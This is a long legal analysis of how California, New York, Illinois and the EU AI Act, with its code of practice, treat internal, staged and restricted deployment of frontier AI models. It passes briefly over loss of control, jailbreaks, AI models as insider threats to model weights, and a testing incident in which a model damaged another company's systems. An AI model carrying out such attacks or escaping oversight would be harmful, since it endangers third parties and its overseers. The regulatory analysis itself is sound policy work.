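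Which risks a framework covers matters as much as how strictly it treats them. Anthropic lists cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation among the risks in its compliance framework, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, did not require the restriction on Mythos Preview. The same decision about a later model would fall within the subject matter of the compliance framework, whose terms Anthropic has a legal duty to follow.

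### New York before and after the amendment

New York's legislature initially passed a much stricter law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it foreseeably available to third parties. A company's own use counted as deployment unless it was for training, developing or evaluating models or for complying with the law. The act also prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

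Together, these provisions would have limited how a company could use a model internally. A developer that judged a model too dangerous to sell could have used it in its own business only with safeguards that made that use reasonably safe. Restricting access would have helped the developer comply by reducing the risk that the law covered, but it would not have exempted the developer from the law.

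The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed this ban first among the RAISE Act's differences from SB 53. The ban's main weakness was that the act did not define "unreasonable". A developer that released a model to only fifty vetted partners might have had to go to court to learn whether that limit was strict enough to comply.

The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) drops the ban and follows California's law closely. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, with the same exclusion for development and evaluation. Internal use no longer counts as deployment, but the framework must address it. That requirement uses the same terms as California's, including "extensively", which is undefined.

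The amendment broadened the law in one respect. The original counted harm caused by another person, such as a partner's employee, only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm and the person's conduct was a foreseeable, probable consequence of those activities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York dropped this language. A developer's risk assessment must now consider any foreseeable and material risk that the model will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, even if a partner's misuse is the more direct cause.

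| Law | Is use by staff deployment? | What does not count as deployment | Ban on unreasonable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No | Outside access mainly to develop or evaluate the model | No |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Yes | Training, developing or evaluating models; complying with the law | Yes |
| RAISE Act as amended | No | Outside access mainly to develop or evaluate the model | No |
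| SB 315 (Illinois) | No | Outside access mainly to research, develop or evaluate the model | No |

New York's act still differs from California's. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, while California's requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A phrase like "proportionate access controls" should therefore be harder to defend in New York. New York's act also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A model used only by staff in San Francisco might fall outside the act, but giving a single partner in Manhattan access would probably bring the model under it.

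Large developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, so they must register even if they keep the model in-house. Their partners don't have to register, because companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

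New York can also settle the open terms without a new statute, because the Department of Financial Services office that will administer the act can make rules to implement it. Those rules could presumably define "extensively". California's Department of Technology only advises, through yearly recommendations on which models and developers the law covers, so any clarification of "deploy", "third party" or "extensively" there will have to come from the courts or the Legislature.

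### Illinois

The three states define deployment in nearly the same way, although Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses California's definition but adds the word "researching" to the exclusion, so access mainly for researching the model also doesn't count as deployment.

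The addition helps a university group that wants to study how a model reasons, which might not count as "evaluating" it in California's sense. It probably doesn't help a chemist who wants to use the model to design drugs, because the research has to be about the model. A developer that offers the same access in all three states must still stay within the narrower exclusion in California and New York.

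From 1 January 2027, SB 315 requires large developers to register to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The duty to publish a report on deployment appears to start then too. The duty to write and follow a framework begins a year later, as do the independent audits, so during 2027 Illinois will not require a company to keep to an access restriction it has promised in a framework. This should make little practical difference, because California's law will usually already require a large developer to follow its framework.

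## When the EU AI Act reaches limited or internal use

Under the state laws, a developer deploys a model by letting a third party use it. Under the EU AI Act, most duties for general-purpose models apply to developers that place a model on the Union market. Supplying a model to even one European customer almost certainly counts as doing so. The Act doesn't explicitly state whether a company can place a model on the market by giving it to its own staff. The answer depends on how to read the Act's definitions together with a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law.

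### Placing on the market and putting into service

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, contains the three key terms. A developer makes a model available on the market when it supplies the model for distribution or use on the Union market "in the course of a ...", even if nobody pays. It places the model on the market the first time it does this. Putting into service means supplying an AI system for first use, either directly to a deployer (anyone who uses the system under their own authority in their work) or for the supplier's "own use in the Union".

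The first two terms apply to both models and systems, but putting into service applies only to systems. A model becomes part of a system when a developer adds components such as a user interface. For example, a company's coding agent is a system, and the language model it runs on is a model. The company's own use of the agent can therefore bring the agent directly under the Act, but the model is covered only if the company has placed it on the market.

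The distinction between systems and models matters because the Act imposes few duties on most systems. The heaviest apply to high-risk uses, such as some hiring tools. The European Commission's online Q&A about the Act cites an early estimate that 85% of systems would face no requirements. An internal coding agent would probably be among them. The dispute over internal use is mainly about the model inside the agent, because it may be a systemic-risk model, which brings much heavier duties for its provider.

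### Access for a few partners

The Act's definition of "making available" sets no minimum number of customers. A developer that lets a single bank in Frankfurt use its model under a commercial contract has supplied the model for use on the Union market, even during a free trial.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models give nine examples of "placing on the market". They include first making a model available in the Union through a programming interface, through a cloud service, or by copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. None of the nine depends on how many people use the model. The copying example also suggests that "market" does not mean the general public, because it describes one customer's private copy.

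Limiting access does not take a model out of the systemic-risk class either. A developer can contest that classification by showing that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk, although the same safeguards count towards the developer's duty to reduce it. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable harm to public safety, which a model that can break into power stations could cause with only one user. The definition also refers to a model's "reach", which is very small for a model with fifty users, but reach is only part of the definition. Restricted access counts later, when a signatory of the code of practice judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

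It is less clear whether the Act covers access for outside testers. Unlike California's law, the Act does not expressly exclude access given mainly to evaluate a model. If a developer asks a laboratory in Paris to attack its model's safeguards before release, the developer could argue that it has not supplied the model for use on the market, or that the work falls under the Act's exemption for testing. Both arguments are weak if a bank uses the model to secure its own software.

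### When no partner is in the EU

A developer that supplies a model only to American firms, for use in America, has not placed it on the Union market. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the examples in the final version all refer expressly to the Union or European market.

A partner can still bring the model into the Union. Suppose a security company in Texas builds the model into a scanning tool and sells the tool in Spain. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model counts as placed on the Union market when the tool goes on sale there. The original developer is the model's provider unless it has excluded distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. If the developer has done so, the Texan company becomes the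 provider, with duties for a model that it did not train and may not be able to inspect. A developer that runs a partner programme outside Europe therefore has good reason to put an express exclusion in every contract.

Multinational partners raise a similar problem. If a bank in New York signs the contract and its engineers in Dublin log in, the developer is probably supplying the model for use in the Union. The developer could prevent this by blocking European connections or limiting the contract to named offices.

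Article 2(1)(c) of the Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people in the EU use their AI system's output. Read broadly, this rule could apply whenever someone in the EU installs a software update that an AI system helped to write. But the rule applies to systems and does not mention models, so by itself it would not impose the systemic-risk duties on the model's developer.

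### Mythos Preview

The Commission does not appear to have stated publicly whether Anthropic placed Mythos Preview on the Union market. The main legal comment is *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, which the law firm CMS published soon after the model's announcement. CMS had little doubt that Mythos Preview would qualify as a systemic-risk model but was unsure whether the EU had any authority over it at the time. In particular, CMS found it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that was used to attack software in the EU if Anthropic had blocked access to it there.

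CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely, if necessary, on the exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thought Project Glasswing probably wasn't testing of that kind.

The exemption looks weaker than CMS suggests. It covers research, testing and development "regarding" an AI model, but Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, more as a tool than as the subject of the work. Anthropic could better argue that no partner used the model in the Union, so it did not need the exemption. Several launch partners have large European operations, so that argument would depend on where their engineers were and what the contracts allowed.

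CMS also noted that the Commission could designate Mythos Preview as a systemic-risk model, apparently without evaluating it first, but thought this unlikely to be productive. Designation determines how strictly the Act treats a model, but the developer can still argue that it has not placed the model on the market.

In April it was unclear whether the European AI Office had been able to use Mythos Preview. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (10 September 2026) reports that the EU later got access to Anthropic's strongest model, though by then this may have been a successor to Mythos Preview.

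### Staff-only versions of a released model

The Act probably already covers some internal models because their developers have released closely related models. The Commission treats every version a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns general abilities from vast amounts of data. The model's lifecycle begins with the start of that run and includes later training, whether before or after release.

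Suppose a company sells a model in Europe, trains it further until it is much better at hacking, and lets only its own security team use the new version. In the Commission's view, the new version still counts as the same model, which is already on the market. The company must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks throughout its lifecycle, which should include the risks of the staff-only version. If a company instead developed the same capabilities in a model from a new pre-training run and used it only internally, it could argue that it has no obligations yet.

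The same rule should cover two-tier releases such as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic describes as one underlying model. Once the filtered version is on sale in the EU, the version for vetted users is on the market too, even if none of those users is European.

The rule can also help a developer. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027. The Commission accepts that a product released today under a new name might still benefit from the delay if it comes from an old enough pre-training run. Outsiders often can't tell whether a product qualifies, because that may depend on unpublished details of the training.

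### The argument that internal use counts

The harder case is a new model that only staff use. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, sets out the argument for covering it. The most persuasive version has five steps:

1. The Act applies to AI developers whether they are based in the Union or elsewhere.
2. An internal tool is an AI system, because the definition of a system doesn't distinguish between staff and customers.
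3. A company that gives the tool to its staff in the Union puts it into service for its "own use".
4. The tool contains the company's own general-purpose model.
5. Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be considered to have placed the model on the market.

The fourth step will nearly always hold. A model needs an interface, permissions and connections to other software to do much useful work, so a company that wants it to write code or run experiments has to supply them. A model that researchers only test in the laboratory, however, might never become part of such a system.

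The third step limits the argument to use in the Union. A company whose staff and systems are all in California has not obviously put anything into service in Europe. If engineers in its Paris office use the same coding agent, the step probably holds. Pistillo adds that the rule on output might apply when an American developer's European staff use research that an internal system produced abroad. That would bring the system within the Act but wouldn't by itself complete the argument about the model, because the fifth step requires the company to put the system into service or make it available on the market.

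The fifth step faces the most serious legal objection. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that put systems into service or place models on the market, but it does not mention putting models into service. This omission is consistent with the Act's basis in EU product safety rules, under which duties usually begin when a product reaches the market. In ordinary language, a company that uses a product only internally has not placed it on the market. Courts can use a recital to help interpret an article, but not to override it.

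Pistillo replies that Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means. This seems right, since the Act defines the term broadly enough to need interpretation and the recital deals directly with a company that uses its own model. But it would be unusual for so much to depend on a recital, and a court that wanted to keep duties tied to actual markets could give it less weight.

Pistillo also argues that if the Act covers internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it could apply to a company's narrow internal tools while leaving out the most capable and dangerous models. Lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted that. However, they may have intended lighter rules for general-purpose models, and Pistillo acknowledges that some commentators read the Act that way.

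Another argument does not rely on the recital. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and a similar phrase in the EU's deforestation regulation also covers use in a trader's own business. On that reading, a company could place a model on the market simply by giving it to European employees for their work. Pistillo finds this argument less persuasive because it would leave almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

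Kwon and Casper also read the Act as suggesting that it covers internal use, but they list the uncertainty about its scope among the gaps that could leave internal systems without oversight.

### The exception for purely internal processes

Recital 97 also contains the best argument against coverage. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

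A company has to meet both conditions, and many internal uses fail at least one. A model that screens job applicants for an office in Madrid affects their rights, and one that checks every request to a public chatbot for signs of misuse is probably essential to that service. Coding is less clear, because a company could argue that its programmers could write the software without the model, though this argument weakens as the model does more of the work.

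Using an internal model for research on the next model, the use that worries many researchers most, is even harder to classify. If a company uses an internal model to design the training of a product it will sell next year, it could call the work purely internal because no customer depends on it today. A regulator could answer that the work is essential for providing next year's product. The wording does not settle whether a future product counts.

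The sentence after the exception may remove it for the strongest models. Under that sentence, systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation" because of their potential harm. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an early set of questions and answers, accordingly listed a third condition for the exception, that the model not be a systemic-risk model. On that reading, a frontier developer could never use the exception.

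The sentence containing "always" comes straight after an exception for internal use and would have little purpose there if it did not limit that exception. A developer could reply that an obligation is "relevant" only after a model reaches the market, so "always" adds nothing for a model that never does. That reading is possible but strained.

The Commission's later documents are less definite. The 2025 guidelines include internal use among their nine examples if it is essential for a product or service to third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union, but they do not repeat the third condition. In its online answers, the Commission writes that internal use counts as placing on the market "at least if" one of those two conditions holds. That wording allows the 2024 reading but does not commit the Commission to it.

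### The research exemptions

A frontier developer might claim either of the Act's two research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company "specifically" built and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.

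The words "specifically" and "sole" make the research exemption in Article 2(6) narrow. A general model that both writes code and runs experiments has more than one purpose, and so does one that the company plans to sell later. Under Recital 25, other systems remain within the Act even when people use them for research. The recital also distinguishes "product-oriented" research from scientific research, without defining either.

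Pistillo separates the two by borrowing from the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. He takes two tests from it, scale and purpose. Training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study the failure would pass both. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently when training the next product would fail the purpose test. Most automated AI research at a frontier company would therefore fall outside the exemption.

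The test of scale is less convincing, because scientific work can be very large. Around 3,000 people signed the paper from one of the experiments that discovered the Higgs boson, and OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, pursuing a scientific aim at an industrial scale. EU data protection law also interprets scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. A test based on purpose alone is hard to apply too, because a method that starts as basic research can end up in a product. Pistillo leaves open how far the chemicals regulation should guide the reading of the AI Act.

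The word "or" in Article 2(6) could create a loophole. The exemption covers "AI systems or AI models", so a company might build a research-only system around a general model and claim the exemption for the system. If the claim succeeded, the system would fall outside the Act, and the argument that putting the system into service places the model on the market would also fail. Pistillo treats this as an open question.

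The exemption in Article 2(8) is broader but temporary. It covers work done on a model, such as training and testing, but not work that staff do with it. According to Recital 25, the Act applies once a company puts the resulting system into service. The exemption therefore doesn't establish that internal use falls outside the Act, because it ends once that use amounts to putting a system into service.

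The exemption in Article 2(8) matters most for testing. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, which is testing in the ordinary sense. If a model was not yet in use, the exemption could exclude the test from the Act even though the test damaged another company's systems. The exemption would be harder to claim for a model already on the market or used by staff for other research.

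Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Recital 97 limits this exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of such work, but the article doesn't include the word "sole". A developer could also argue, then, that some research use is enough and that the recital cannot narrow the article. But this literal reading would exclude almost every model before its release, since developers do research on all of them.

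### When the duties begin

For a model that the company eventually releases, the dispute is mostly about timing. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. If internal use in the Union had counted as placing a model on the market under rules like today's, OpenAI would have been the provider of a model on the market from the start of those six months.

Even if internal use does not count, a company that plans to sell a systemic-risk model in Europe cannot wait until launch to address its risks, because the Commission expects providers to assess and reduce them from the start of pre-training. It is much less clear what a company must do if it has no plans to release the model or hasn't decided. The AI Office had said it would clarify how the duties apply during development, but Orrick found no significant explanation in the guidelines.

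### What remains undecided

The European Commission's interpretations of the AI Act do not bind courts. According to its *General FAQ*, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and each case needs its own assessment. The court does not appear to have ruled on internal use. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, so a developer that departs from them risks enforcement action.

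| Situation | Has the developer placed the model on the EU market? | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| One business customer in the EU | Yes | Follows from the definitions and the Commission's examples |
| A partner outside the EU sells a product there with the model inside | Yes; the partner is the provider if the developer clearly excluded the EU | The Commission's view |
| Staff use a new version of a model already on sale in the EU | Yes, if both versions come from the same pre-training run | The Commission's view |
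| Staff use a new model for work essential to a product or service in the EU | Yes | The Commission's view, with room to argue about "essential" |
| Staff in the EU use a new systemic-risk model for purely internal work | Probably | Disputed; depends on Recital 97 |
| Staff use a new model only outside the EU, for purely internal work | Probably not | Untested |
| Researchers only test a new model before anyone puts it to work | Probably not | Article 2(8), with unclear limits |

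The Commission may soon have to decide whether the Act covers models that companies have not released. Its powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026) concerns incidents at AI laboratories and lists Anthropic and OpenAI among its subjects. If those incidents involved unreleased models, the Commission would have to settle this question before it could penalise anyone.

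The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, does not seem to have changed when the Act applies to limited or internal use. The changes the European Commission lists from its original proposal concern deadlines for high-risk systems, relief for smaller companies, and supervision, and none alters the definitions in Article 3 or the research exemptions. However, the proposal would give the AI Office oversight of systems built on general-purpose models as well as the models themselves. One authority could then decide both whether a company had put an internal tool into service and whether, in doing so, it had placed the model on the market.

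## How the EU code of practice treats staged access

The code of practice sets out one way to meet the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models. It lists limited access as one safeguard providers can use, but a provider that plans to serve only a few customers must still complete a full assessment before any of them gets the model.

The relevant part of the code is the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to systemic-risk models. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the drafting, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online as *Safety & Security Chapter*, has ten commitments divided into numbered measures. Under the code's stated objectives, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), following the code is not conclusive evidence that a provider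 complies with the Act.

### From identifying a risk to going ahead

Measure 1.2 describes the full assessment. The provider first identifies the risks the model could create. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could occur, and estimating how likely and severe it would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate". Next, the provider uses criteria already in its framework to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider adds safeguards and starts the assessment again.

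To set the criteria under Measure 4.1, the provider must define tiers, or levels of risk, for each of the four compulsory risks, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The provider must also justify how its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. The code sets neither the tiers nor the acceptable amount of risk.

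A provider might, for example, put a model in its second cyber tier if the model can break into three of ten well-defended test networks without help, and in its third tier if it can break into eight. The provider's framework would outline the safeguards needed at each tier. In a template framework from METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, the company likewise first compares test results with the tiers, then judges whether its safeguards are effective enough for that level of risk.

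The provider must also leave a safety margin that allows for later gains in the model's capabilities, tests that underestimated them, and safeguards that someone bypasses or disables. In the invented case, limiting the model to fifty organisations and monitoring its internal use cut the yearly chance of catastrophe to 0.36%, against a limit of 0.4%. If attackers took over partner accounts twice as often as the provider assumed, the total would be about 0.46%. One wrong assumption would therefore be enough to exceed the limit, and the case for a restricted release usually depends on several.

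### Where limited access counts

| Step | What limiting access can change |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks | The provider considers its release strategy and the number of users as possible sources of risk |
| Analysing risks | Scenarios and estimates can assume fewer people in a position to misuse the model |
| Comparing with tiers | Nothing if the tiers measure only capability; possibly the result if they include estimates of risk |
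| Choosing safeguards | Staged access is itself a safeguard, and the release strategy affects how strong the others must be |
| Deciding whether to go ahead | A provider that finds the risk unacceptable can restrict the model and assess it again |

The code refers to access so often that a provider could count the same restriction twice. Suppose a provider estimates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophic misuse with general access and 0.1% with access limited to fifty partners. If it then lists staged access as a safeguard and divides by ten again, it gets 0.01%, which is wrong because the 0.1% already reflects the restriction. No measure expressly warns against this, but the provider must give the AI Office a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out, which should make the error easier to spot.

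The chapter also lists characteristics of systemic risks, two of which affect how well restriction works. Some risks grow with a model's reach, and limiting access helps with those. Restriction is less reassuring for risks with an "asymmetric impact", where a few people or events can do disproportionate harm, because one stolen account may be enough to cause it.

Limiting access can also affect how hard the provider tests the model. The provider's testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the attackers in its risk scenarios. A provider whose scenarios include only careless employees at partner firms could therefore justify weaker tests than one whose scenarios include a spy agency using a partner's account. The second scenario is more sensible for a model valuable enough to restrict.

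The more providers rely on a safeguard, the more thoroughly they must test it. The chapter's examples are attacks on the model itself, such as jailbreaks and retraining that removes its refusals, but the same principle should apply to vetting. If a release is acceptable only because the provider vets users, the provider ought to have testers apply under false identities and try to take over approved accounts. But the code doesn't specify such tests, and a provider could argue that they fall outside the rules on evaluating models.

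### Restriction as a safeguard and as a response

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that can withstand attack, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy", a phrase OpenAI repeats in its compliance framework. The measure gives eight examples, including staged access. A provider can limit API access to vetted users, widen access gradually as it monitors the model after release, or initially withhold the weights from download. OpenAI's plan to admit more defenders to Daybreak Blue over time resembles the gradual widening of access. The examples are optional, so a provider may release a model to everyone if its other safeguards are good enough.

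Measure 4.2 also uses restriction as a response to a failed assessment. A provider may go ahead with developing a model, making it available or using it only if the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the provider must make it acceptable before proceeding. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The examples of restriction are changes to licences and limits on use, so a provider can restrict what customers do with the model as well as who can use it.

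Suppose a provider finds a model too risky for general release. It restricts the model to fifty security firms under Measure 4.2, then cites that restriction under Measure 5.1 as the safeguard that makes the release acceptable. This is legitimate if a new round of assessment finds that the risk of releasing the model to those firms is acceptable. The provider cannot skip that round by arguing that the restriction already fulfils what the code requires when risk is too high.

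The wording, context and purpose of Measure 4.2 favour a strict reading, in which a provider that restricts a model must still reassess its risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses the same three criteria to interpret another part of the chapter. Measure 4.2 requires the provider to make the risk acceptable "prior to proceeding", and it lists the new assessment along with the restriction, not as an alternative to it. If restriction could replace assessment, nobody would have to check whether the restriction worked. There is some support for a looser reading, because the measure mentions restricting a model as well as withdrawing it. The drafters apparently expected some models to stay on the market after a provider had found the risk unacceptable.

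The looser reading is more plausible for a model that customers already use. A provider might discover months after release that a model is much better at hacking than its tests suggested. It could limit the model to vetted defenders the same day, but reassessment would take longer, since under the chapter at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations. On a strict reading of Measure 4.2, the provider would have to cut off the defenders too until it had finished. That could leave them worse protected if attackers had a similar model. The measure doesn't clearly settle what should happen during the reassessment.

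The stricter reading would have mattered for Mythos Preview if any partner's access put it on the EU market. Anthropic's published risk analysis left out harm from outside use, but an assessment under the code would have had to include what the partners, or someone using their accounts, might do with the model. Anthropic may have addressed this in unpublished documents.

### Development, internal use and wider access

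The code also applies before release. During development, the provider must run lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute or "user access", so a provider could require new tests before it expands access to a model from twenty researchers to its whole staff. If the results are worrying, the provider must assess the model more thoroughly.

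Measure 4.2 covers "use", which the chapter's glossary defines to include the provider's own use. A signatory therefore can't keep using a model with unacceptable risk internally just because no customer has it. Whether the Act itself covers a model that never leaves the company is a separate dispute. However, a full assessment is compulsory only before the model goes on the market and after certain later changes. A provider could use a model internally for months relying on the lighter tests, though it would have to judge throughout that the risk was acceptable.

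Two of the chapter's recitals help establish how thorough that judgement must be. One calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, and the other for reading the measures in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Together they suggest that a model with access to a company's code and training runs needs something close to a full assessment, while a model in a sealed test environment may need much less. This approach still depends on the provider recognising early that a model is dangerous, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face break-in.

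The code does not relax its security requirements for models with few users. The provider must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, including from insiders, a term that covers AI models as well as staff. It must also limit how many people can access the weights without going through a secured interface. The only exemption is for a model less capable than another whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

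A provider that widens access may have to repeat the full assessment. Measure 1.2 requires this if the reasons for calling the risk acceptable no longer hold, for example because use of the model has changed materially. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the assessment before offering the changed version. Opening an unchanged model to more people may not count as such a change, in which case the provider only has to finish within a "reasonable" time. But under Measure 4.2, a provider that can foresee an unacceptable risk from wider access must deal with that risk first.

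### How tiers can favour a closed setting

Every tier must refer to capability, but Measure 4.1 lets a provider add other criteria, including estimates of risk. For example, a provider's top cyber tier could cover models that can break into hardened systems and have more than a 1% chance per year of contributing to a major attack. A model with the same capabilities might then be in the top tier if it is released generally but below it if access is limited to fifty partners.

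If a provider defined the top tier by capability alone, it would have to place the model in that tier and then argue that limited access made the remaining risk acceptable. The provider might reach the same decision, but the AI Office could see how much the argument depended on the restriction. If the tier's definition also includes access, the restriction has already affected the model's rating, and the framework might not require the top tier's safeguards.

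CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that because providers must set their criteria in advance, they can't adjust their tolerance for risk just before a deployment decision. The requirement limits such adjustments but doesn't rule them out. A provider must approve its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, but Measure 1.3 also lets it update the framework. It would have to explain any change in a changelog and give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. A provider that loosened a tier shortly before a restricted release would therefore leave a record of the change, and the office could ask why it was made.

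### The case for discretion and the case against

The chapter's recitals explain why providers have so much choice, though the chapter gives no specific reason for including staged access. The best ways of making these models safe are still changing, so a provider that can achieve equal or better safety more efficiently should get credit for it. The drafters also favour targeted safeguards, such as ones that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful medical abilities. Vetted access fits that aim well because it can exempt specialists from the filters applied to the public.

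The chairs and vice-chairs describe difficult trade-offs and legal constraints in a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, but they call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They also recommend regular reviews, for instance every two years, and expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. Because the code is flexible, the regulator needs enough expertise to tell a good justification from a poor one.

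Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented industry's involvement as an advantage. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," she said, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Critics see a conflict of interest in rules that leave so much for companies to decide. CSET points out that companies had almost never defined how much risk they would accept, and that commercial interests can easily make them less cautious. A restricted release is open to the same pressure, since big customers may pay well for early access.

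The code's rules on who manages risk partly address this problem. A provider can satisfy them by, among other things, assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. That executive still works for the company and applies the company's own tiers.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects that the code requires providers to justify their criteria but lets them decide what counts as adequate justification, so value judgements can pass for technical findings. For example, when OpenAI tested Astra's abilities, it counted refusals as successes. This was a cautious choice about which error to prefer, but nothing in the system card distinguished it from a technical choice. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish its own list of the points where such judgements arise, and that providers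 explain their choices at each one.

For staged access, the list could include who counts as vetted, how many partners a "limited" release may have, and what would make the provider end the release. The office could then see whether one company treated fifty partners as low risk while another treated five thousand the same way. A provider could still choose badly, because the proposal would not set fixed safety standards. Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set them while the technology changes so fast.

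Three civil society groups argue in an open letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, evaluation results. METR (2025) based a later version of its template mainly on the chapter, but added that it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". The warning is about a template with blanks to fill in, not about the code itself, but it does show that a framework can follow the chapter's structure without making a model safe.

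### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies that may have no systemic-risk model. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties of this kind, and the Commission treats signing the safety chapter as optional for companies that are not developing or planning such a model.

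xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), and it has since done so. It must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Its commitments on restricted deployment are the same as those of the full signatories. If it gives trusted partners a version of a systemic-risk model with fewer filters in the EU, it has committed to assessing that version under the measures described above.

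Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), and is not on the Commission's list. Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it either. These companies have not committed to following Measures 4.2 and 5.1, though the Act still binds them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the code or to be meeting its three chapters in another way. The inference is based on the office's first formal requests, sent on 24 August 2026. A non-signatory that relies on limited access should therefore expect questions much like those a signatory has to answer, but without an agreed method for answering them.

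## What must be reported, to whom and when

Most reporting duties depend on who is using a model, so a developer that widens access in stages takes on different duties at each stage. For example, a hypothetical company trains a new model in 2027, when SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU rules will all be in force. It earns more than $500 million a year, has offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin, has signed the code of practice, and already sells older models. Its staff start using the new model on day 0. Ten partners, two of them in the EU, get access on day 45, vetted applicants on day 120, and the general public on day 200.

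### Training passes the limits

The training run starts 120 days before staff use, on day −120, and performs 3 × 10²⁶ operations at a steady pace over 90 days. It passes the EU threshold of 10²⁵ after 3 days and the American threshold of 10²⁶ after 30.

The EU notice is due before either of those dates. Article 52(1) of the AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. Companies book computing power for a run of this size well in advance. If managers approve the plan on day −150, the notice is due by day −136, more than two weeks before training starts.

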